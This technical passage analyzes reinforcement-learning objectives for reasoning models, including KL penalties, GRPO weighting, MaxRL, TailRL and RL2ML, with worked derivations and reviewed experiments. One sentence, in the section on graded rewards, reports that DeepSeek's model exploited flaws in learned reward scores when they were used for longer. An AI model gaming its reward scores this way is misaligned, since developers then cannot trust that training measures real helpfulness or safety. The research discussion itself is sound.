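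Published penalties are weak by this measure. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about 70 billion. At the optimum, even a pass rate of one in a million would rise above 99.99%. Real training stops far short of this, so the formula describes the limit of training rather than the models it produces.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reweighting as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which outputs are good. The derivation requires rewards of zero or less, so that the exponential of the reward can be a probability. The toy rewards meet this condition after we subtract 1 and divide by $\beta$. A correct trace then counts as good with probability 1 and a wrong trace with probability $e^{-1/\beta} = 1/9$. A larger $\beta$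 would raise the probability for a wrong trace and make the evidence less reliable. Conditioning on "good" gives 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 again.

The objective is also an ELBO, in which the trained model is the approximate posterior $q$ and the reference model is the fixed prior. In EM terms, this is an E-step without an M-step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, which is roughly an M-step.

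Korbak and colleagues argue that the divergence, not reward maximization, explains why the method works. Maximizing reward alone drives a model towards the few outputs with the highest reward. Minimizing a divergence also works outside reinforcement learning, for example with the forward KL. They add that the Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a method to reach it. Rejection sampling and policy gradients can then both approximate the same target.

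The mathematics is sound but limited. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$, and that it does not explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments. It also does not cover training without a KL penalty, which is now common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many reasoning projects turn the penalty off. Liu and colleagues argue that this is justified because a learned reward model becomes unreliable far from its training data, whereas a rule-based verifier does not. Stopping early or clipping also keeps a model near its starting point, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result holds for such implicit constraints.

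### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

Nobody can sum the KL divergence over all traces, so training estimates it from samples. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_\theta(z)$, the two common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Both average to the reverse KL from the trained model to the reference. $K_3$ is usually less noisy and never negative. But an unbiased estimate of a quantity does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. For either estimator $K$,

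$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,K(z) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta K(z) + \sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,K(z)\,s(z).$$

Software that places $K$ in the loss and differentiates it computes only the first term. Subtracting $K$ from the reward gives only the second.

The difference can be large, as the toy question shows. Suppose the trained model now gives the three traces probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, while the reference still gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The adjustable parameter is again the log-weight of trace A. Trace A is now more likely than under the reference, so the penalty should push its probability down, which corresponds to a positive gradient here.

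| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.158 |
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.158 |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 |
| $K_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | 0.320 |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.162 |

$K_1$ in the loss imposes no penalty on average and only adds noise. $K_3$ in the reward pushes A further from the reference. $K_3$ in the loss has the gradient of the forward KL, so it moves the model in a sensible direction but changes the optimum. With Huang and colleagues' formula for a forward-KL penalty, the optimal toy model has probabilities 0.66, 0.16 and 0.18 instead of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. For traces of many tokens, $K_3$ in the loss matches the forward KL less closely, because the estimator compares the two models one token at a time on text sampled from the trained model.

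Shah and colleagues tested the four options on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the MATH problems with leave-one-out baselines. $K_1$ in the loss made some runs unstable, and $K_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength. The other two options trained stably, but $K_1$ in the reward gave better final models. At $\beta = 0.05$, its relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The correct gradient, which $K_1$ in the reward provides, therefore helped both models, but they differed in which subject benefited more.

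A correct penalty can do worse than none. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, and a run without a penalty did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. The penalty was more useful when the model trained on traces written many updates earlier. In that setting, both stable options prevented failures that occurred without a penalty, although none of the four options has an exactly correct gradient for such old samples.

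### Graded rewards, tools and environments

The policy gradient works for any numerical reward, including a negative one. DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages within its traces, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. For general requests, learned models scored helpfulness and safety, but only during the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model to exploit flaws in the scores. *DeepSeekMath* tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, weighting each token by the sum of the normalized rewards from that point on.

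Combining rewards can lose information in GRPO. In a group of two attempts, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. *SAW* (2026) describes a remedy called GDPO, which normalizes each kind of reward separately before adding them.

A likelihood can represent some graded rewards. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, one can treat it as the probability that a judge accepts the trace, and the expected reward is then the overall probability of acceptance. Huang and colleagues outline such an extension. But a plain likelihood of recorded answers has no natural place for rewards such as readability or speed, which do not concern whether the answer matches.

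Tools and environments add text that the model did not write, such as search results or error messages. The probability of the whole record is then a product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. Only the model's probabilities depend on $\theta$, so taking the gradient of the logarithm removes the environment's part:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \Pr(\text{record}) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{model's tokens}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{text so far}).$$

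*ReSkill* (2026) masks the environment's tokens in the GRPO update. Training doesn't require knowing how the environment works, as long as the model can act in it. A sampler that works backwards from the answer has a harder task, because it cannot make up the search results it needs and must find actions that produce them.

Chance in the environment also separates the Bayesian reading from reward maximization. Suppose a model can either give a partial answer worth 0.5 or call an unreliable tool that leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both choices have an expected reward of 0.5, so the KL-penalized objective multiplies the weight of each by $e^{0.5/\beta} = 3$, again taking $e^{1/\beta} = 9$. Conditioning on a good outcome also multiplies the partial answer's weight by 3, but it multiplies the tool call's weight by the average of 9 and 1, which is 5. The posterior therefore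 favors the tool call, as if the model could control whether the tool works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu) raises a related objection to treating reinforcement learning as inference. It argues that an agent must also consider how its actions affect what it will observe later, since an uncertain option can be worth trying for the information alone.

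## Do the two accounts maximize the same quantity?

The two accounts maximize the same quantity for a single question, but not over a whole dataset. Reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward maximizes the average pass rate, while maximum likelihood maximizes the average logarithm of the pass rate. *From Language to Programs* (2017) made the same comparison for a model that writes a hidden program whose output is the answer.

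### Average pass rate and average log pass rate

For one question, the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $1/p$, so the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. When many questions share the same parameters, the factor $1/p$ also changes how much weight each question gets. This relation between the two gradients is behind STaR's underweighting of difficult questions.

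Suppose that training on two questions could end in either of two models.

| | Pass rate, question 1 | Pass rate, question 2 | Average $p$ | Average $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | −2.36 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 | −0.95 |

Model 1 has the higher average pass rate but the lower average log pass rate. Averaging logarithms ranks models by the geometric mean of their pass rates, which is 0.095 for Model 1 and 0.387 for Model 2. One question with a pass rate near zero therefore greatly lowers the score.

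The objectives conflict only when a model must trade accuracy on some questions for accuracy on others. A model that always answers every question correctly maximizes both. Real networks have limited capacity and training stops early, so these trade-offs are common.

### Each weighting rule has its own objective

The policy-gradient methods in the previous section differ mainly in the weight they give to each attempt. Researchers usually choose this weight to reduce noise, but Davis and Recht show that the choice also determines what training maximizes.

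They consider objectives that average $h(p)$ over the questions, where $h$ is some increasing function. The gradient for one question is then $w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$, with $w = h'$. To find $w$ for a given method, take one attempt from a group of $M$, and let $s$ be the number of correct attempts among the other $M-1$. The method gives the attempt a weight $b_s$ if it is correct and $a_s$ if it is wrong. Since the average score is zero, adding the same constant to both weights changes nothing on average, and only the gap $b_s - a_s$ matters. Averaging the gap over the possible values of $s$ gives

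$$w(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{M-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{M-1-s}.$$

For example, suppose a method makes two attempts and averages the scores of the correct ones. A correct attempt gets twice the weight it has in plain REINFORCE if the other attempt fails, and the same weight if the other succeeds. The expected relative weight is therefore $w(p) = 2(1-p) + p = 2 - p$, and the method maximizes $2p - p^2/2$ instead of $p$.

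With many attempts per question, the common rules lead to simple functions.

| Weighting rule | $h(p)$ | $w(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone (REINFORCE) | $p$ | $1$ |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ |
| Average over the correct attempts | $\log p$ | $1/p$ |

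The small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation moves its objective closer to $p$. One can also start with a smooth function $h$ and construct a method whose objective approaches $h$ as the groups grow, by setting the gap $b_s - a_s$ to $h'(s/(M-1))$.

### From plain reinforcement learning to maximum likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* arrives at the logarithm from the other side, by expanding it in powers of the failure rate:

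$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The quantity $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, which is one minus pass@k. Differentiating each term gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k = \bigl(1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

The first term alone is the gradient of plain reinforcement learning, so in this sense reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The expansion is around $p = 1$, so the approximation is good for questions the model nearly always gets right and poor for hard ones. At $p = 0.5$, four terms add up to 1.875 of the full weight of 2, but at $p = 0.01$, it takes 69 terms to reach half of the full weight of 100.

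Stopping after $T$ terms gives an intermediate objective with weight

$$w_T(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

MaxRL, the method that the paper builds on this series, makes $N$ attempts at a question. If $K$ of them are correct, it averages their scores:

$$\hat g_N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, s(z_i) \quad \text{if } K \ge 1, \qquad \hat g_N = 0 \quad \text{if } K = 0.$$

REINFORCE uses the same sum but divides it by $N$. Dividing by $K$ makes the estimate unbiased for the series cut off at $T = N$. The proof is short. If at least one attempt succeeds, the correct attempts are samples from the posterior, so their average score has mean $\nabla_\theta \log p$. At least one attempt succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The overall mean is therefore

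$$\bigl(1-(1-p)^N\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log p = w_N(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

*ANCORA* (2026), which uses this estimator in self-play training, interprets it the same way. On a question with $p = 0.01$, 16 attempts give an unbiased estimate of the maximum-likelihood gradient about 15% of the time and no estimate otherwise.

Davis and Recht had analyzed the same averaging rule four months earlier. With $N = 2$, the weight is again $2 - p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes their result as one about the limit of many samples, but Davis and Recht also give the exact objective for a finite group, $\sum_{k=1}^{M} \text{pass@}k/k$, which is the same truncated series up to a constant.

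Extra attempts make the estimate less noisy under both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but under MaxRL they also change the objective. At $p = 0.01$, the MaxRL weight is 14.9 with 16 attempts and 72 with 128, so two MaxRL runs with different group sizes maximize different quantities.

Training can target $\log p$ exactly by sampling until a fixed number of attempts succeed, but at $p = 0.01$ each success takes 100 attempts on average. TRICE comes close to this target with one new attempt per question, but outdated stored traces introduce some bias.

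The version of MaxRL used in practice also subtracts the average score of all $N$ attempts, the control variate described earlier. It skips this subtraction when every attempt fails. The subtracted amount averages to zero only if it is subtracted every time, so skipping it removes the last term of the series. With 16 attempts at $p = 0.01$, the weight falls from 14.9 to 14.0.

### An easy question and a hard one

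The table compares the weights on $\nabla_\theta p$ at three pass rates. The GRPO row for 16 attempts uses Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups but omits the small constant in the denominator.

| Method | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, many attempts | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 1.0 | 2 | 14.9 |
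| Maximum likelihood | 1.0 | 2 | 100 |

GRPO gives the hard question five times the weight of the medium one with many attempts, but only about twice the weight with 16. With 16 attempts, GRPO's weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, however small the pass rate is, while MaxRL's can approach 16. GRPO also gives extra weight to very easy questions, which MaxRL and maximum likelihood do not.

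A large weight can still produce a small update, because $\nabla_\theta p$ equals $p$ times the average score of the correct traces, so it shrinks as the pass rate $p$ falls. Multiplying each method's weight by $p$ therefore shows how strongly that method pushes the model towards its correct traces.

| Method | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, many attempts | 1 | 0.10 |
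| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 1 | 0.15 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 |

GRPO gives hard questions more influence than plain reinforcement learning does, but less than maximum likelihood does. This is why some researchers say it gives hard questions extra influence and others say it neglects them.

The weights also affect how long the model takes to learn a hard question. Suppose the model has one parameter for each question, the log odds of success, and training follows the exact gradient in small steps. The table shows the total step size (the number of steps times the learning rate) needed to raise the pass rate to 0.5.

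| Objective | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 108 | 1,013 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO, many attempts) | 20 | 63 |
| $\log p$ | 5.6 | 7.9 |

In this simple model, when the starting pass rate falls by a factor of ten, the time needed to escape it grows almost tenfold under plain reinforcement learning but by less than half under maximum likelihood. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) proves more generally that, for any differentiable model with bounded scores, reinforcement learning needs a time at least proportional to $1/p_0$ to escape a small initial pass rate $p_0$.

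A higher learning rate would make up for the difference only if every question were equally hard, because a rate that suits hard questions may be far too high for easier ones. The calculation also assumes exact gradients. Since MaxRL's weight never exceeds the number of attempts, its advantage over plain reinforcement learning is limited on questions with extremely low pass rates.

### Does rejection sampling favor easy questions?

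Two of the papers reach different conclusions about rejection sampling because they describe different procedures, and both derivations are correct. According to *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, fine-tuning on accepted samples is biased towards easy questions. Davis and Recht find that rejection sampling comes close to maximizing $\log p$, which has no such bias relative to maximum likelihood.

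*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* assumes that all accepted traces go into one training set and count equally. If $p_k$ is the pass rate of the model that wrote the traces and $q_k$ its posterior, the average gradient for one question is

$$p_k \sum_z q_k(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x).$$

The sum moves the model towards the posterior, and the factor $p_k$ appears because easy questions supply more accepted traces. Davis and Recht instead divide each question's total by its number of accepted traces, which removes the factor, except that a question with no accepted traces still contributes nothing.

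For example, 32 attempts at each of two questions with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.01 produce an average of 16 and 0.32 correct traces, respectively.

| How accepted traces count | Average influence, medium question to hard question |
|---|---|
| All equally | 50 to 1 |
| All equally, but at most 10 per question | about 31 to 1 |
| Averaged within each question | about 3.6 to 1 |

The second rule, which ReST-EM used for its mathematics problems, still leaves a large imbalance. The last ratio is not 1 to 1 because the model has only a 28% chance of producing at least one correct trace for the hard question in 32 attempts.

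The same paper derives the corresponding results for reinforcement learning. With a yes-or-no reward, each update moves the model towards its own current posterior, with strength $p$ for plain reinforcement learning and $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for GRPO. Both strengths increase with the pass rate, so both methods favor easy questions by this measure. Phan and colleagues made essentially the same point about STaR in 2023, although the later paper presents the bias as previously unnoticed.

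None of these weights changes the target for an individual question. A network flexible enough to fit every question's posterior at once would reach the same optimum on the pooled traces as on the averaged ones. The bias matters when the network lacks the capacity or training time to fit every posterior well.

### When log p is a likelihood

$\log p$ is the log-likelihood of the recorded answer only when no other answer is correct. In the earlier task of naming a prime above 100, suppose the dataset records 101. A model answers 101 with probability 0.1, 103 with probability 0.5, and 105, which is not prime, with probability 0.4. The likelihood of the recorded answer is 0.1, but the probability $p$ of being correct is 0.6. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded answer would move probability from 103 to 101, even though both are correct. Maximizing $\log p$ treats them as equally good. Davis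 and Recht compare this to classification problems in which an example has several acceptable labels.

One can still treat success as the observation, which is mathematically consistent, but one has to assume success for every question rather than collect data on it. The usual statistical arguments for maximum likelihood are therefore weaker here, because they concern how well a model recovers the process that generated the data.

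*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* notes that log-likelihood encourages accurate probabilities. This matters when the recorded answers vary. Suppose 70% of human raters would give a response a 4 and 30% would give it a 3, and the dataset records the answer of one rater chosen at random. Maximum likelihood trains the model to answer 4 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. Maximizing expected reward trains it to answer 4 every time, which matches a random rater 70% of the time instead of 58% but hides the disagreement. If the observation is always "correct," there is no variation to recover, and every increasing function of $p$, the probability of a correct answer, has its maximum at $p = 1$.

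Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. They compare the choice to choosing between logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard classifiers that penalize errors differently but often give similar results. They are right that the functions share an optimum if the model can reach it. But they acknowledge that the choice may affect the path of training, and the escape times above suggest that the effect can be large. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls maximum likelihood the principled objective. For reasoning models, when many answers are correct, it supports this mostly with experiments.

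Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analogy to graded rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, their objective, TailRL, is the average log probability of exceeding a threshold $\tau$ drawn at random from that range:

$$\int_0^1 \log \Pr\bigl(r(z) > \tau\bigr)\, d\tau.$$

With a yes-or-no reward, every threshold below 1 defines the same event, and the objective reduces to $\log p$. To estimate the gradient, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the attempts whose rewards exceed it. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. All three share the credit up to 0.2, the top two share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best attempt gets all of it from 0.5 to 1. Their weights are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.717, compared with 0.067, 0.167 and 0.333 under plain REINFORCE.

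Ramasubramanian and colleagues interpret this as the log probability of passing an audit in which each of many independent attempts must exceed its own threshold, scaled by the number of thresholds. The audit is an analogy too, and it depends on the reward scale. Squaring all the rewards would change the objective but not the ranking of attempts.

### Past the likelihood point

Nothing in the mathematics requires the weights to stop at $1/p$. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies the family

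$$w(p) = p^{-\gamma},$$

in which $\gamma = 0$ is plain reinforcement learning, $\gamma = 1$ is maximum likelihood, and larger values emphasize hard questions even more. At $p = 0.01$, the weight is 10 for $\gamma = 0.5$, 100 for $\gamma = 1$ and 10,000 for $\gamma = 2$. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* also connects reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood through a continuous family of objectives.

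As with MaxRL, a finite number of attempts gives a truncated version of the objective. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for this version. The estimator multiplies the average score of the correct attempts by a factor that depends on how many attempts were correct. The table shows this factor for 16 attempts.

| $\gamma$ | 1 correct attempt | 8 correct attempts | 16 correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
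| 0 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 1 |

At $\gamma = 1$, the factor does not depend on the number of successes in a group. It increases with the number of successes when $\gamma < 1$ and decreases when $\gamma > 1$. Zheng therefore treats maximum likelihood as a natural boundary within the family, but not as the best choice for every purpose.

Raising $\gamma$ past the boundary adds noise. At $p = 0.01$ with 16 attempts, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the question's average update by about 8 and its variance by about 70. Most groups still contain no correct attempt, so a few lucky traces can dominate the update for a whole batch. Mistakes in the dataset cause a related problem at any positive $\gamma$. If the recorded answer is wrong, a good model will rarely produce it, so the question will get a large weight, as if it were very hard.

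The best $\gamma$ also depends on the measure of success. Zheng calculates how much a small update of fixed length improves a chosen metric, under the simplifying assumption that updates for different questions don't interfere. Without sampling noise, the improvement is greatest when each question's weight is proportional to the metric's sensitivity to $p$. For single-attempt accuracy, this sensitivity is the same at every pass rate, so the best $\gamma$ is 0, which is plain reinforcement learning. For pass@8, the sensitivity is $8(1-p)^7$, so with one question at $p = 0.5$ and another at $p = 0.01$, the best $\gamma$ is about 1.2, slightly past the likelihood point if one ignores truncation.

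Zheng's analysis is theoretical and covers one small training step at a time. Repeatedly taking the step that most improves single-attempt accuracy now can leave accuracy on hard questions near zero for a long time. If training on $\log p$ improves single-attempt accuracy more than training on $p$ does, the gain must come from effects outside this calculation, such as faster progress on hard questions over many steps or better performance on new questions.

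## Does maximizing log-likelihood produce better reasoners?

Zheng's one-step calculation favors plain reinforcement learning when the goal is single-attempt accuracy. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares whole training runs, in which MaxRL mostly ended with higher single-attempt accuracy than the methods that optimize it directly. The experiments cover image classification, mazes, grade-school word problems and competition mathematics. Training used one update per batch of fresh samples, so clipping had no effect and the methods differed only in how they weighted attempts.

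### Image classification with a known likelihood

An image classifier has no hidden reasoning, so one can compute the probability of the correct label and maximize its logarithm directly, which is ordinary cross-entropy training. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The other methods sampled labels and gave a reward of 1 for each correct one.

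An untrained network guessed correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. Plain reinforcement learning barely improved on this, with pass rates still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps. GRPO learned more, and improved with more samples per image, but stayed below cross-entropy. MaxRL came close to cross-entropy with 1,024 or more samples per image.

Part of this gap may come from step size. Nearly every image starts at a pass rate of 0.001, where the gradient of $p$ is 1,000 times smaller than the gradient of $\log p$. A much higher learning rate might therefore have provided some of MaxRL's benefit early in training. The researchers tried learning rates only up to ten times the standard one, which cannot offset a thousandfold difference. The experiment confirms that MaxRL approaches maximum likelihood as samples increase, but it is weaker evidence that the balance between easy and hard questions matters.

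### Many mazes and few word problems

The maze experiment used a transformer with about 3 million parameters and one million different 17 × 17 mazes. After a short supervised phase, the model trained for 9,000 steps of 256 mazes each, so each maze came up only about twice. The number of attempts per maze ranged from 4 to 128. MaxRL with 4 attempts did better than the leave-one-out method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

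For word problems, the researchers trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a language model with 360 million parameters, on GSM8K for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). GRPO and the leave-one-out method reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, overtook them at about 30 epochs and was still improving when training ended. GRPO would have been the better choice for a run of only 10 epochs.

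The table shows the final results in percent. The maze columns come from a lower-compute run with 32 mazes per step, 20,000 steps and 128 attempts per maze. An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its output varied, and PKPO directly maximizes pass@16.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
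| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL also beat PKPO at pass@16, by 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K and 92.2% to 76.7% on mazes, even though PKPO trains directly for that metric. Training directly for a metric therefore does not guarantee the best score on it.

A likely reason is that early successes determine what the model can learn from later. On the GSM8K training questions, GRPO and the leave-one-out method pushed most pass rates towards 0 or 1. MaxRL kept finding at least one correct trace for a larger share of the questions, so the model could keep learning from more of them.

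### Competition mathematics and the "20 times" figure

The largest runs trained the Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. On four mathematics tests, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or higher than GRPO's. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, MaxRL also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model. With the 1.7B model, MaxRL again trailed GRPO early in training.

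The researchers summarize these results as an efficiency gain of "up to 20×" over GRPO. This figure compares how many samples the two trained models need at test time to reach the same pass@k. It does not measure training speed or accuracy. The ratio can be large even when the accuracy gap is modest, because pass@k often rises slowly with $k$. For example, if each doubling of the samples adds 2 percentage points, a model that trails by about 9 points needs about 20 times as many samples to catch up.

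The figure also assumes a perfect verifier that picks out the correct answer whenever one appears. That is realistic for formal proofs, and often for programs with good tests. Without a verifier, one can take the most common answer, but the gains are mostly smaller. With 4,096 samples per problem, the most common answer from the 4B MaxRL model was right on 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, compared with 7 for GRPO. On BeyondAIME, a harder test, MaxRL scored 14% and GRPO 7%. On MATH-500 and Minerva, with 2,048 samples, MaxRL led by less than 2 points.

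With a perfect verifier, the same 4B model solved 27 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, compared with 23 for both GRPO and the base model. It solved three problems that neither of the other models did. The researchers take this as a sign of new capabilities, but the model gave only 15 correct answers in 12,288 attempts at those three problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would produce about 12 correct answers.

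### Does a shared optimum make the choice irrelevant?

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer $\log p$ to $p$, because both have the same optimum. They add that the best choice depends on the context, and that the practical effect of that choice is hard to predict when there are many questions.

The experiments are consistent with the shared optimum, but none of the reasoning models came close to it. A network with 3 million parameters may be too small to solve every maze, and the Qwen3 models trained for only 1,000 steps. On GSM8K the limit was data. The argument for a shared optimum is also incomplete there, because it concerns the training questions and the goal is accuracy on new ones. Two models that answer every training question correctly can still differ in their accuracy on new questions.

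Davis and Recht are right that the choice depends on context, as the first 10 epochs on GSM8K show. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, add another objection to the statistical case for the logarithm: the model generates its own training data, which changes as the model learns. Their method weights each question by where its pass rate falls in the current distribution of pass rates, so a pass rate of 10% can count as hard in one dataset and ordinary in another. They report consistently better results than GRPO and other baselines.

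### Is the likelihood point best on a limited budget?

Zheng argues that it often is not, but did not train any models to test this.

The theory gives a condition under which it is better to stop short of maximum likelihood. In Zheng's family of weights $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 1$ is maximum likelihood, raising $\gamma$ makes the update longer and usually improves the target metric faster. If, at $\gamma = 1$, the length grows proportionally faster than the improvement, a slightly smaller $\gamma$ gives more improvement for the same step length.

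Zheng recommends comparing objectives at equal step length, since an objective can appear better just because it takes larger steps. The language-model experiments with MaxRL used the same learning rate for every method, and MaxRL produced larger gradients. These larger gradients probably explain little of MaxRL's advantage if the optimizer rescales gradients, as the widely used Adam does, but a comparison at equal step length would show how much they explain.

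The MaxRL experiments include one intermediate objective, $\sqrt{p}$, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$. MaxRL scored about 20 points higher than this objective at pass@2048 on GSM8K and matched or beat it on all four tests with the 4B model. The experiments did not include any $\gamma$ above 1, so they support $\log p$ over $\sqrt{p}$ and $p$ but do not show whether a higher $\gamma$ would work better.

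### The cost of weighting rare successes

Questions with rare successes also have the noisiest gradients. The table uses Zheng's variance formula to show how this affects a batch, assuming 16 attempts, no control variate, and correct traces whose scores have a mean vector of length 1 and a variance of 1.

| Method | Average update, $p = 0.5$ | Variance, $p = 0.5$ | Average update, $p = 0.01$ | Variance, $p = 0.01$ |
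|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.01 | 0.0012 |
| MaxRL | 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The hard question is about equally noisy under both methods, relative to its own average update. Plain reinforcement learning gives it so little weight that its noise hardly matters, but under MaxRL it adds twice as much variance to the batch as the medium question.

*ANCORA* gives an example with eight attempts and one success. MaxRL gives the correct trace a weight of +7 and each wrong trace −1, whereas GRPO would give them about +2.6 and −0.4. If the one success was a lucky guess, the larger weight reinforces a poor trace more strongly. An optimizer with momentum also carries part of that update into later steps.

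More attempts or larger batches reduce the noise. The MaxRL researchers found that gradient noise fell relative to signal as the number of attempts grew, and that the control variate helped most when attempts were few. In the maze experiments, small batches with only 4 attempts per maze sometimes made training collapse, so they switched to batches of 256.

The table also shows that MaxRL gives a mislabeled question more influence. If the model mistakenly reaches the incorrect recorded answer 1% of the time, the average update for that question is 2% as large as for the medium question under plain reinforcement learning, but 15% as large under MaxRL.

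Questions the model almost never answers correctly mostly waste computation. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, all 16 attempts in a group fail 99.98% of the time, leaving the model unchanged. But when one attempt succeeds, its trace updates the model about as strongly as a whole group of successes would.

### Extensions to graded rewards

The simplest extension of MaxRL replaces the log pass rate with the log of the average reward. The MaxRL researchers tested it with a 16-million-parameter model on mazes where shorter paths earned more, and it beat GRPO on both the average reward and the best of 32 attempts. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of objective to design quantum circuits.

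This extension changes the relative weight of different questions, but not of good and excellent attempts at the same question. TailRL changes both, because it gives extra credit for reward levels that few attempts reach. Ramasubramanian and colleagues, whose team overlaps with MaxRL's, tested TailRL on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The clearest difference came from a task in which Qwen3-1.7B had to make C++ programs run faster. Incorrect programs received no reward, and correct ones received a reward equal to their speedup, so copying the original was a safe way to get 1. Before training, only 2.1% of attempts were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO or the leave-one-out method learned to copy. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward stayed just below 1. Training with TailRL led to more incorrect programs but raised the average reward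 to 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. As in the comparison with MaxRL, training directly for the average reward led to a lower average reward.

TailRL's advantage depended on the starting model. In a maze task with 16 attempts per maze, Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied how often the model found a shortest path before reinforcement learning, from about 1% down to 0.01%. From the lowest rates, TailRL reliably improved the model, but GRPO and the leave-one-out method did not. From higher rates, the three methods performed similarly. On a task of clicking the correct part of a screenshot, TailRL and the leave-one-out method had similar single-attempt accuracy, but TailRL needed only 4 to 8 attempts to match the leave-one-out method's result with 1,024.

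### Other tests and larger models

Independent evidence on MaxRL is mixed. *ANCORA*, which trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write formally verified programs, found no large or consistent difference in final performance between MaxRL's weighting and GRPO's in early runs. These runs were not a controlled comparison, so they neither confirm nor refute the original results. *ANCORA* uses MaxRL's weighting for theoretical reasons. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also uses it, without the control variate.

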